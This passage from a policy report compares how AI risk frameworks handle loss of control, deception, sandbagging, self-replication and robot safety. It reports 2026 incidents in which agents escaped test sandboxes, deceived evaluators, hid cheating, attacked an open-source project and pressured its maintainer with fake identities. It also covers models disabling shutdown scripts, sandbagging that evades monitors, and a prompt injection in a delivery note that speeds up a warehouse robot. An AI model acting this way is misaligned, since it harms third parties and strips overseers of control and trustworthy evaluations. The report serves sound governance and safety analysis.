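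Using an existing threshold lets officials compare AI with other national emergencies. However, the threshold measures damage rather than the behaviour that caused it. An agent's escape from a test into an empty server would be a deviation, but the same escape could be far more serious if the agent happened to reach a power company.

The degrees are also a poor fit for a model that copies itself onto thousands of computers and then does nothing. It would count as a deviation because it would cause little economic damage, yet it would be very hard to remove. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are not exact.

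### Testing the categories on the incidents of 2026

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity exercise and entered Hugging Face's systems. A United Nations scientific panel reviewed the case in its first brief, according to *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* by the Chinese broadcaster 青州广电 (2026). Without human instruction, the agents opened communication between environments that OpenAI had meant to isolate, deceived their evaluators and tried to hide that they had cheated.

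Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told their environment was simulated, although a configuration error had given them internet access. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

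AISI's case came from a single challenge on 28 July, which it ran 122 times with several models. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that in 10 of those runs, about 8%, an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the person who approved changes. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest.

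AISI accepted that its set-up had partly enabled the behaviour. Some configuration errors made it appear to agents that the task had no permitted solution, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But the errors don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

The next table shows the closest category for each case, whether or not the document was in force at the time.

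| Document | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's four cases | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Loss of control; cyber offence | Loss of control; cyber offence | Loss of control; cyber offence |
| Framework 3.0 | Unexpected model behaviour; autonomous cyberattack | Autonomous cyberattack | Unexpected model behaviour; autonomous cyberattack |
| SB 53 | Possibly deception of the developer | Probably none | Probably none |
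| NIST's generative AI list | Information security | Information security | Information security |
| AISI's research areas | Autonomous systems | Autonomous systems | Autonomous systems; human influence |
| The developer's own framework | Cybersecurity | Possibly sabotage | Cybersecurity for OpenAI's model; possibly sabotage for Anthropic's |
| White House Accord | Unintended access to systems | Unintended access to systems | Unintended access to systems |

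Framework 3.0 fits these cases well partly because TC260 wrote it after they happened. A box in its section on model risks describes models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. The earlier versions described a self-aware AI competing for power, a scenario that would have fit these cases poorly.

SB 53 is a poor fit for these cases because none of the accounts describes a death, an injury or catastrophic damage. Its clause on deception might cover the Hugging Face case, but only if the agents' deceit showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. NIST's category covers the damage but does not indicate that the intruder was acting without instructions.

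The strictest definitions exclude all of these incidents because people regained control. On Stix and colleagues' scale, they would count as deviations unless much larger losses came to light. No incident in 2026 would therefore have counted as loss of control under a framework that used only a strict definition.

The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify under a grading scheme that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published five months before it. The scheme adapts a method that intelligence services use to warn of threats. It has seven indicators, such as deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 involves widespread incidents in real use, at least three indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The intrusion began in a controlled exercise,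 which suggests Level 1, but the agents' deceit, concealment and entry into a real company's systems are closer to Level 4. The levels work less well when a test itself causes the harm.

These problems also occur in non-American models. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed an AISI testing sandbox in August.

### What the October review found

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. It focuses on systems that actively seek power or resist correction, and leaves out gradual loss of control, in which people hand over too many decisions.

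Three of the reviewers independently rated each study's construct, content and external validity as reasonable, a reason for caution or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, such as real deception instead of text memorized from training. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

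A study's evidence was speculative if any of its ratings was "insufficient". Otherwise, it was weak if most ratings were "caution" and strong if most were "reasonable". The study's result determined whether the evidence counted for or against the property. For example, one "reasonable" and two "caution" ratings would make deception "weakly plausible" if the study found deception and "weakly implausible" if it found none. The reviewers then combined the studies of each property.

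| Property | Judgement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, many in artificial settings |
| Reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Weakly plausible | Two studies that agree |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation and goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in new situations) | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments or both |
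| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | The strongest study found evidence against it |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies that disagree |

Uuk and colleagues rate loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. The rating for situational awareness is especially sensitive to scoring, since stricter scoring would make it "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could make it "weakly plausible".

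No study had high external validity. This may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, since a responsible researcher can't release a model onto the internet to see whether it escapes. The incidents of 2026 add some realism because the agents acted against real systems and people. But most were isolated events, with no count of how often similar agents behaved well, and AISI's 122 runs mixed several models.

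The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It probably favours studies with striking positive results, which attract more attention than studies that find nothing. Even with this bias, the evidence reached only the weaker grade.

### Whether harm without a human author needs its own category

Security rules usually address attackers, and criminal law usually addresses people who act with intent, so neither clearly covers an agent that breaks into a company while trying to finish its task. After its own incident, AISI concluded that harm can come from capable agents exceeding their authority in research settings, as well as from people misusing public models. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want governments to treat loss of control as a security priority even if the worst case has only a 5% probability. *The 2026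 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) already has a heading for assessing loss-of-control risk, separate from evaluating systems.

Product-safety law has long dealt with harm that nobody intended, so the lack of human intent does not by itself justify making loss of control a new risk category. A carmaker can be liable for a crash caused by faulty brakes, and a court could reason about a faulty agent in a similar way.

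Resistance to correction is a better reason to treat loss of control as a risk category. Recalls and repairs depend on people noticing a fault and being able to switch the product off, and a faulty brake does nothing to prevent either. TC260 cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Uuk and colleagues consider a system that resists correction much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

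However, the failures around the 2026 incidents were often ordinary. Anthropic's tests had a configuration error, and AISI was not actively monitoring its runs, which it now plans to do. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University of China, told 青州广电 that strong guardrails and solid outside supervision would have prevented most such cases. Zeng also said that the agents had no wish to hurt anyone and had learned unacceptable methods from human behaviour on the internet. On this view, better isolation and training would deal with the problem, and existing frameworks already include both.

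Much of the practical advice from researchers who worry about loss of control is familiar to security engineers. Stix and colleagues recommend checking whether a setting is high-stakes, removing tools an agent doesn't need and giving it the fewest permissions its task requires. They add that a more advanced system might manipulate people into granting it extra tools or permissions, in which case the reliability of a limit on access would depend on the person in charge of it.

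Safety engineering helps somewhat with that problem because it examines people and procedures as well as machines. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three safety engineering methods to a coding agent at a fictional AI company. The paper defines loss of control as being unable to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. An engineer could use that definition without deciding whether the agent had its own goals, and could apply it equally to a hijacked agent.

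Whether a framework lists loss of control as a separate category probably matters less than which risks its categories cover. TC260 puts autonomous cyberattacks in a cybersecurity category, but the entry does not require an attacker and would cover most of the 2026 incidents. A separate loss-of-control category with a strict definition would have missed those incidents. The existing security and product-safety categories mostly lack a test of whether people can still stop an agent after it has started to misbehave.

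### Evidence that could decide the question

If security measures are sufficient, fixing them should make uninstructed attacks very rare, even as models become more capable. AISI could repeat its July challenge with the configuration errors corrected, a permitted solution in every run and an isolated copy of the internet. If the attacks stopped, 122 clean runs would still be too few. By the same approximation that applies to rare disasters, the true rate could be as high as:

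3 ÷ 122 ≈ 2.5%

It would take about 3,000 clean runs to bring that upper limit down to 0.1%. The runs would also have to use one model at a time and look realistic, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than in ordinary use.

A second experiment could order agents to stop halfway through a task and record whether they comply, delay or work around the order. If they nearly always comply, loss of control looks like a familiar problem of access and supervision. The case for a separate category becomes much stronger if agents resist more often as they become more capable, and stronger isolation changes only how they resist.

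Reports of real incidents could answer the same question if they recorded whether anyone had instructed the action, which safeguard was missing and whether the first attempt to stop the agent worked. They would also have to arrive sooner. In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for healthcare statistics and opened non-public files. 青州广电 reports that OpenAI notified the government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox.

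## How deception and self-proliferation are covered or omitted

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, they also deceived their evaluators. Frameworks disagree about what type of problem such deception is, and similarly about self-proliferation, such as an agent copying itself to another computer without permission.

### Disagreement over type

The online shop's refund agent could deceive people in several ways. It might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when it has sent nothing, which harms the customer and may break existing consumer law. It might habitually report unfinished tasks as finished, a propensity the model's developer could try to reduce by retraining. Or the model inside it might deliberately fail a test of its hacking skills, which harms nobody at that point but means the developer can no longer rely on the test. A framework that lists "deception"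 only as a harm to users includes no action for the developer or the tester.

Self-proliferation can be classified as a capability, which a tester measures by checking whether a model could rent a server and start a copy of itself there. It becomes an incident once a copy is running without permission. It is also a route to loss of control, because switching off the original would not stop the copy. AISI defines self-replication as a model creating new copies of itself without an explicit prompt. This definition covers both the ability to replicate and the tendency to do so unprompted, but AISI's benchmark measures only the ability.

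*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* groups self-replication, resistance to shutdown and deception of overseers under "autonomy and control". It puts exploiting loopholes in instructions in a separate category. For example, a refund agent that pays everyone to reduce complaints is exploiting a loophole, but if it also hides those payments from the shop, it is deceiving its overseers. The two can look alike from outside, so a tester needs evidence of concealment to tell them apart.

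### The wording in each framework

The EU's AI Act bans systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, but it does not mention models that deceive their testers. Its preamble lists self-replication as an example of a systemic risk but attaches no duty to it.

The Code of Practice goes much further. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reproduces its lists of 13 capabilities and nine propensities that developers should consider. The capabilities include deceiving people, evading human oversight and self-replication, which shares an entry with self-improvement. The propensities do not include deception, but they do include related tendencies, such as resisting changes to a model's goals. The Code covers sandbagging separately in its testing rules, which require methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators.

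TC260's Framework 3.0 classifies deception as a model defect, under the same heading as hallucination. It describes models that break rules to complete a task, and says they may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators or hide their real abilities. This description applies even when a model is doing an ordinary task and has no hostile aims. An accompanying box cites industry reports of models that recognised they were being tested, then lowered their performance or concealed their actions to get a better result. TC260 warns that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less valid.

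Unlike the 2024 version of the framework, the entry on model behaviour does not mention AI copying itself, but taking outside resources is often an early step towards self-copying.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report an incident in which a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law sensibly excludes tests designed to elicit deception, since researchers would otherwise have to report their own experiments. The exclusion probably doesn't cover a model that deliberately underperforms on a test of weapons knowledge, since that test is meant to elicit the model's best effort. But the developer would first have to establish that the poor result was deliberate.

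SB 53 has no entry for self-replication. Developers must report the unauthorised removal of a model's weights if it causes death or injury, so they would probably not have to report a model that copied itself to a rented server and did nothing else.

NIST's list of 12 generative AI risks includes neither deception by the model nor self-replication. The list's entry on information integrity concerns falsehoods that reach the public, and NIST's separate taxonomy of attacks applies only where there is an attacker. The Berkeley profile for agents, which builds on NIST's framework, adds self-proliferation. A company that used both would have a reason to check whether its agent could copy itself, but both are voluntary.

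Developers mostly treat these behaviours as parts of other risks. OpenAI's framework includes sandbagging and autonomous replication among its research categories, which have no High or Critical level. Anthropic's policy covers sabotage, and the company's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk considered sandbagging and a model's escape from company control as ways sabotage could happen. Google DeepMind's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness covers the abilities a model would need to mislead its overseers. Its first framework, in 2024, also had a critical level for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves on rented hardware, but the current version does not.

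The table shows whether each failure mode is absent, named or operative, and how the framework treats it.

| Framework | Deception | Sandbagging | Self-proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Operative, as a harm to users | Absent | Named, in the preamble |
| EU Code of Practice | Operative, as a capability | Operative, as a flaw in testing | Operative, as a capability |
| TC260's entry on model behaviour | Named, as a model defect | Named, as hiding abilities | Named in part, as taking outside resources |
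| SB 53 | Operative, as an incident | Absent by name; possibly reportable as deception | Absent by name; removal of weights reportable if someone is hurt |
| NIST's generative AI list | Absent as a model's own behaviour | Absent | Absent; the Berkeley profile names it |
| AISI's tests | Operative | Operative | Operative, as a capability |
| OpenAI | Operative in part, through misalignment safeguards | Named, as a research category | Named, as a research category |
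| Anthropic | Operative, as sabotage | Operative, as a form of sabotage | Operative in part, as a form of sabotage |
| Google DeepMind | Operative, as a tracked level | Operative in part, through the same level | No level of its own |

### The UK's replication tests

AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, groups its tasks into 20 evaluations. Some require a model to pass financial services' identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results over time on 11 of the 20. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

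These 11 evaluations cover all four stages of replication, so the rise isn't limited to the easier early steps. But progress was uneven. In the third quarter of 2025, the top scores were 80% for obtaining a model's weights, 84% for obtaining computing power, 46% for starting a copy there and 70% for keeping it running. If a single model had all four scores and each stage were independent, its chance of completing the whole sequence in one attempt would be roughly:

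0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70 ≈ 0.22

Retries could raise that figure. But the top scores may come from different models, the tasks are simplified versions of real ones, and a real attempt would also have to go undetected. AISI concluded in December 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

That conclusion is now a year old, and the figures predate all the models involved in the 2026 incidents. In AISI's later Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra completed long attacks on a hardened network, so long sequences of steps are probably less of an obstacle than they were. But nobody was defending that network, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model could copy itself unnoticed.

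RepliBench doesn't show whether models would try to replicate themselves. AISI's 2025 report found no evidence of spontaneous attempts, and the two studies of autonomous replication in the October 2026 review by Uuk and colleagues had conflicting results.

### The sandbagging tests

Researchers have shown that models told to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, can do badly on dangerous tasks while performing normally on harmless ones, and can do so subtly enough to fool automated monitors, especially on complex tasks. AISI confirmed that even open-weight models several generations behind the leading ones can sandbag subtly.

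AISI tried two ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A "black box" monitor reads a model's answers and written reasoning, while a "white box" probe looks for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity. With small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, but the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. With a larger model that had to use tools in a complex task, both became less accurate. Sandbagging was also harder to detect in models trained to imitate weaker ones than in models told to underperform.

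One likely reason is that monitors confuse sandbagging with honest mistakes, which are more common on hard tasks. If sandbagging were rare, even a fairly good monitor would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 90% of sandbagged runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 10 runs in 10,000 involve sandbagging, the monitor will raise 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct.

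AISI also used a black box monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for unprompted sandbagging. It found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, although a few recognized that they were being tested and behaved differently. By the statistical rule of three, the true rate of such reasoning could still be about 0.1% of runs, even if the monitor missed nothing. The search could not rule out sandbagging that leaves no trace in the written reasoning.

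TC260's box suggests that the situation had changed by September 2026, because it describes models lowering their performance after recognising a test. But it doesn't identify the models or explain how the tests worked. Those details matter because many reports of models lying or hiding abilities come from staged experiments. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, explains that researchers give a model a goal, then add conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to evade oversight. Such an experiment can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

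The Star's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that agents running on Chinese models, not only American ones, have deceived people, got around restrictions and concealed failures.

### What public benchmarks test

Most developers don't use AISI's private tests, so the content of public benchmarks matters too. Prandi and colleagues took six well-known benchmarks, with 194,955 questions in all, and had a language model match each question to the capabilities and propensities in the Code of Practice. They checked the model's labels against those human experts gave to a sample of 597 questions. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested self-replication, evasion of human oversight or autonomous AI development.

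The choice of benchmarks explains much of this result. About 59% of the questions came from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and another 30% from a test of social bias. Prandi and colleagues left out benchmarks of coding and mathematics. A multiple-choice question can't show whether a model can rent a server, so the zero is stronger evidence about the tests developers commonly report than about all the tests they run. Even so, high scores on these benchmarks wouldn't show that a developer had assessed loss of control.

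Later work has narrowed the gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* catalogues 40 benchmarks, from 2023 to early 2026, that test how agents behave when they can take actions. However, it finds that these benchmarks cover outside pressures, such as attacks and harmful requests, much more than risks that come from the agent itself. It also warns that counting the benchmarks that cover a risk often overstates how thoroughly they test it.

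Results can depend heavily on the benchmark. The same study ran 12 models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when rankings don't agree at all and 1 when they are identical. *W* was 0.10, with no statistical evidence of agreement. None of the four benchmarks tests the autonomy and control category, so the finding doesn't bear directly on deception or replication. However, the disagreement makes it risky to treat one benchmark as a measure of an agent's overall safety.

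*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four main risks and tests 18 models. Its loss-of-control category includes deception and power-seeking. Because models may have memorised published questions, the ratings count only results on reworded versions and in simulated work settings that put the model under pressure. Counting each model's worst response to an item instead of its average lowered scores by 14 to 37 points. Some of that fall may come from the rewriting, since a human check found that only 83% of sampled changes preserved the original harm.

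Public benchmarks can therefore supply some evidence on loss of control, unlike the six in the 2025 study. But Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is uneven across risks. A single score for loss of control also doesn't show whether a model is bad at copying itself or whether the benchmarks barely tested this ability.

### Whether a category needs a valid test

One objection to naming these risks is that a category is of little use without a valid test. A developer could run the best available monitor for sandbagging, find nothing and record the risk as assessed, even if the monitor misses most cases. That record might make regulators more confident than they would have been without the category.

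Supporters reply that naming a failure prompts people to build a test for it. AI Safety in China reports that in February 2026 the state research institute CAICT added deception, loss of control and model self-awareness to its safety benchmark. TC260 had already named loss of control in its framework, although that doesn't prove the framework caused the change. The Code's influence is easier to trace. Prandi and colleagues could identify the missing questions only because they had the Code's list for comparison, and Emmerson and colleagues built their dashboard around the Code's categories.

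But tests don't always need an official category. AISI published RepliBench in April 2025, before the Code's final text. Tests make models safer only if someone acts on the results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that, according to the organisation's monitoring of leading models, safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated.

The reply is more convincing for self-replication than for sandbagging. Testers can divide replication into steps and observe each one, including whether a copy is running on the server. A sandbagged answer can be identical to an honest wrong answer, so testers have to infer why the answer is wrong. Naming sandbagging has directed research towards that problem, but there is no reliable test yet.

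### When the test itself is in doubt

A model that deceives its evaluators undermines every scheme based on measured capability, including schemes for dangers unrelated to deception. If a model hides its knowledge of biology, its developer may rate its biological weapons risk too low and release it without the necessary safeguards. TC260's grading by level of intelligence has the same weakness, as does the UK's approach, which depends almost entirely on measurement.

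The dashboard's formula illustrates the problem. Users can combine a model's safety score, *s*, with its score on a separate capability index, *c*, using a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1:

score = *s*¹⁻ʷ × (100 − *c*)ʷ

A higher result means a safer model. With *s* = 64, *c* = 75 and *w* = 0.5, the result is √(64 × 25) = 40. If the model underperformed on the capability index and scored only 51, the result would rise to √(64 × 49) = 56, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

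The EU's classes are less exposed to deception in tests because they rely on training computation and intended purpose, which are crude guides to danger but don't depend on test results. A model can't change how much computation its developer used to train it, and a recruitment agent is high-risk however badly it does in a test. The Code's assessment of a model's risks does depend on tests, so deception could still affect which safeguards a developer chooses.

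Testers can make sandbagging harder. In a CCTV News report republished by 央广网, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies said testers should keep adjusting the content, scope and setting of their tests as the technology changes. This would make tests harder for a model to recognise. Developers could also compare a model's results with those expected from its training computation and the results of earlier models. A surprisingly low score in one dangerous subject would justify retesting with different methods, but this comparison would miss a model that underperformed only slightly and stayed just below a threshold.

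## Whether robots and vehicles belong with software agents

A model may behave differently when it controls a machine than when it answers in writing, so tests of its written answers can mislead even if the model is not deceptive. Frameworks classify such machines differently. China's Framework 3.0 puts embodied AI in its own category, alongside agents. The EU, the US and the UK mostly leave robots and vehicles to the law on products, machinery, roads and workplaces, much of which predates language models.

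The difference matters more as robots start to take instructions in ordinary language. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* explains that older robots used separate programs for perception, planning and control, while newer ones use a large model that turns a request such as "unload the truck" into movements. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoid robots in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

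### China's four embodied risks

TC260 lists four risks for embodied systems. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Risk | Causes and problems in the framework | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensor interference, false signals, obstructions, sudden changes in light | Sunlight from a loading door hides a worker from a robot's camera |
| Physical execution | Hallucinated decisions, recognition errors, faulty control algorithms or hardware | An arm swings through a space where someone is standing |
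| Human interaction | Human-like design, crossed bodily boundaries, emotional dependence, unclear responsibility | A worker wrongly expects a humanoid to step aside as a colleague would |
| Group coordination | One robot's failure, flawed protocols, unexpected group behaviour, infiltration by an attacker | One robot's wrong map spreads through the fleet and blocks an exit |

The entries on perception and physical execution describe risks that depend on having a body. The entry on human interaction is less specific to embodied systems, since a chatbot can also make someone emotionally dependent.

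Vehicles belong to this category too. TC260 mentions transport, drone swarms and cars that coordinate with roadside equipment. *具身智能安全* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of more than 20 Chinese experts, also counts self-driving cars as embodied AI, along with robots and robot arms.

The category adds to China's product rules for these machines. In February 2026, a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan for standards on humanoid robots and embodied AI. The plan's six parts cover common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. It sets out which standards to write, so a manufacturer can't test a robot against it yet.

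### How EU law covers a robot

The EU's purpose test applies to robots, but most would be classed as high-risk under the other route, which covers regulated products and their safety components.

In July 2026, the European Union narrowed its definition of a safety component. The term now covers AI whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. It excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

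*AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) summarises three examples from the Commission's draft guidelines that show which lift software counts as a safety component. Software that monitors the cable and shuts the lift down when the wear becomes unsafe is a safety component. So is software that controls how fast the doors close, because a fault could injure someone. Software that chooses the order of floors is not a safety component. The draft predates the July amendments, but the examples fit the new wording. In a warehouse, choosing which parcel to fetch next resembles choosing the order of floors, while setting a robot's speed resembles controlling the doors.

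The amendments also moved machinery out of Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where products must meet the Act's own high-risk requirements, and into Section B, which already included cars, aircraft and trains. A robot in Section B can still be high-risk under the Act, but its technical duties now come from machinery law.

The change was meant to avoid overlapping rules. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, says a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards, notes that the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. techUK reports that medical devices stayed in Section A. A surgical robot and a warehouse robot could therefore use the same arm and model but be subject to AI requirements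 under different laws.

European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Several of its requirements suit autonomous robots:

- a robot must not act beyond its defined task and movement space;
- people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe;
- nothing may prevent it from stopping after a stop command;
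- its control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders, where the risks call for this.

These rules for stopping a machine are firmer than most AI frameworks' rules for stopping an agent, such as the online shop's refund agent, which needs no emergency stop.

However, the Machinery Regulation singles out machine learning for its strictest assessment procedures only when the learning system has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensures a safety function. Suppose a language model plans a robot's work while an ordinary laser scanner prevents collisions. The model may not count as ensuring safety, so the manufacturer could probably assess the robot without an outside body. If no outside assessment is required, the robot would also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class. It's unclear whether a model that stops learning before sale is "self-evolving".

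The regulation excludes cars, which have their own approval system, and many household appliances, such as robot vacuum cleaners. It also excludes machines specially designed for the military or police.

By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's high-risk duties. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. EUROGIP more cautiously says that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. The Machinery Regulation may apply for more than 18 months without the added requirements. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act, but most of those are also late.

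### Roads and workplaces in the UK and the US

The UK has a detailed law for self-driving vehicles but nothing similar for other robots. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. To count as safe, it must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives itself. Ministers planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

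A warehouse robot in Great Britain falls under machinery regulations from 2008, which are based on the old EU directive, and under employers' general duty to protect their workers. EU machinery law still applies in Northern Ireland, where the Department for the Economy (2026) has assessed the July amendments.

The United States regulates robots and vehicles by sector. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets standards for vehicles, and manufacturers certify that they meet them. The agency also collects reports of crashes involving automated driving. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. Drones and medical robots have their own federal regulators.

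The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace robots mostly through employers' duty to remove recognised serious hazards. The technical detail comes from industry standards, mainly R15.06, the American version of the international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. Employers don't have to follow R15.06, but an inspector can cite it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard. California's SB 53 covers some violent acts by a frontier model, but one worker's injury would fall far below its harm threshold.

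### What AI developers say about robots

None of the capability thresholds described earlier for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind concerns controlling a robot. A model could therefore become much better at moving heavy objects near people without crossing any of them.

Google has a separate approach for its robots. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese. Each layer has holes, but a hazard causes an accident only if it gets through every layer. For example, a model might fail to identify an instruction as dangerous, but a limit on the robot arm's force could still prevent an injury.

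*The Case for Physical AI Safety* counts more than $18.7 billion raised by companies building models for robots and estimates that dedicated funding for robot safety "rounds to zero". The estimate comes from a new robot safety group with an interest in attracting funds, but the gap would still be large if the group had missed several grants.

### Models that refuse in writing and comply with an arm

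*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) is the most direct test of whether a model's safety training carries over to a robot. Researchers from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Robocurve gave seven leading models harmful instructions and varied only how each model could act. It could answer in text, write code for a robot, or use images to directly control the position of the robot's gripper or the angles of its joints.

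In text, the models refused 73% of the requests. When they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused only 18–25%, even when the researchers told them what the objects were. The results on a physical robot were similar for gripper control and somewhat higher for joint control:

| Control method | Models | Physical trials | Refused, physical robot | Refused, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
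| Gripper position | 6 | 612 | 18% | 19% |
| Joint angles | 3 | 252 | 41% | 31% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the physical robot. Some models missed the hazard, some named it without working out the consequences, and others recognised the danger and acted anyway. When models refused, they often did so because they were unsure what an object was, not because the action was harmful.

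A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to do the task, so these figures overstate how often the robot would have caused harm. The two rows also cover different numbers of models, so it is hard to tell whether joint control itself led to more refusals. But the drop from 73% is large, and the models were the same. A developer can't use refusals in a chat window as evidence that a robot running on the same model is safe.

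Robots can also be hijacked through text. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) found that the same malicious text succeeded 90% of the time on one simulated household task and 50% on another.

An attacker can exploit a model's safety behavior. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes a warehouse arm that halts when someone shouts a warning, so an attacker can keep stopping it by playing false ones. Instructing the model to distrust audio reduces the problem but makes it more likely to ignore a real warning. A stop button wired separately from the model would let a person stop the arm however the model treats warnings, though false warnings could still halt it.

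### A hijacked warehouse robot

A hypothetical accident shows how the rules divide a single failure. In March 2027, a warehouse in the EU uses a language-model agent to direct a robot bought the month before. The agent reads delivery notes and updates the map of open and closed aisles. The robot travels at 1 metre per second in open aisles and 2 metres per second in closed ones, where nobody should be. Its laser scanner triggers the brakes when anything is within half a metre.

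An attacker hides a sentence in a supplier's delivery note that tells the agent to mark aisle 4 as closed. The agent does so while a worker is labelling boxes there, and the worker steps out half a metre in front of the robot. The robot's stopping distance depends on its speed *v*, its reaction time *t* and its braking rate *a*:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, the distances are:

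at 1 m/s: 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 metres

at 2 m/s: 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 metres

The robot hits the worker at about 1.9 metres per second. At the lower speed, it would have stopped just in time. The scanner and brakes worked as designed, and the agent only followed the instructions in the text.

The table compares how each set of rules would treat the accident, as if it had happened in each place.

| Rules | The hijacked agent | The injury | The link between them |
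|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's framework | Listed as an agent risk | Listed as an embodied risk | Not stated |
| EU AI Act | Covered indirectly, if the model has systemic-risk duties | Left mainly to machinery law | Not covered |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Covered if the agent is part of the control system | Covered | Covered on the same condition |
| UK | AISI can test the model | Machinery and workplace law | No specific duty |
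| US | CAISI has hijacking tests | OSHA and industry standards | No specific duty |
| OWASP's list | Listed as goal hijacking | Not listed | Not listed |

TC260's framework nearly covers the path from a hijacked agent to an injured person. It lists hijacked goals among the agent risks and injuries to people among the embodied risks. But it attributes those injuries to causes such as hallucination and faulty hardware, and does not mention a hijacked agent. A company could assign the two risks to different teams, and neither would test whether a delivery note can change a robot's speed.

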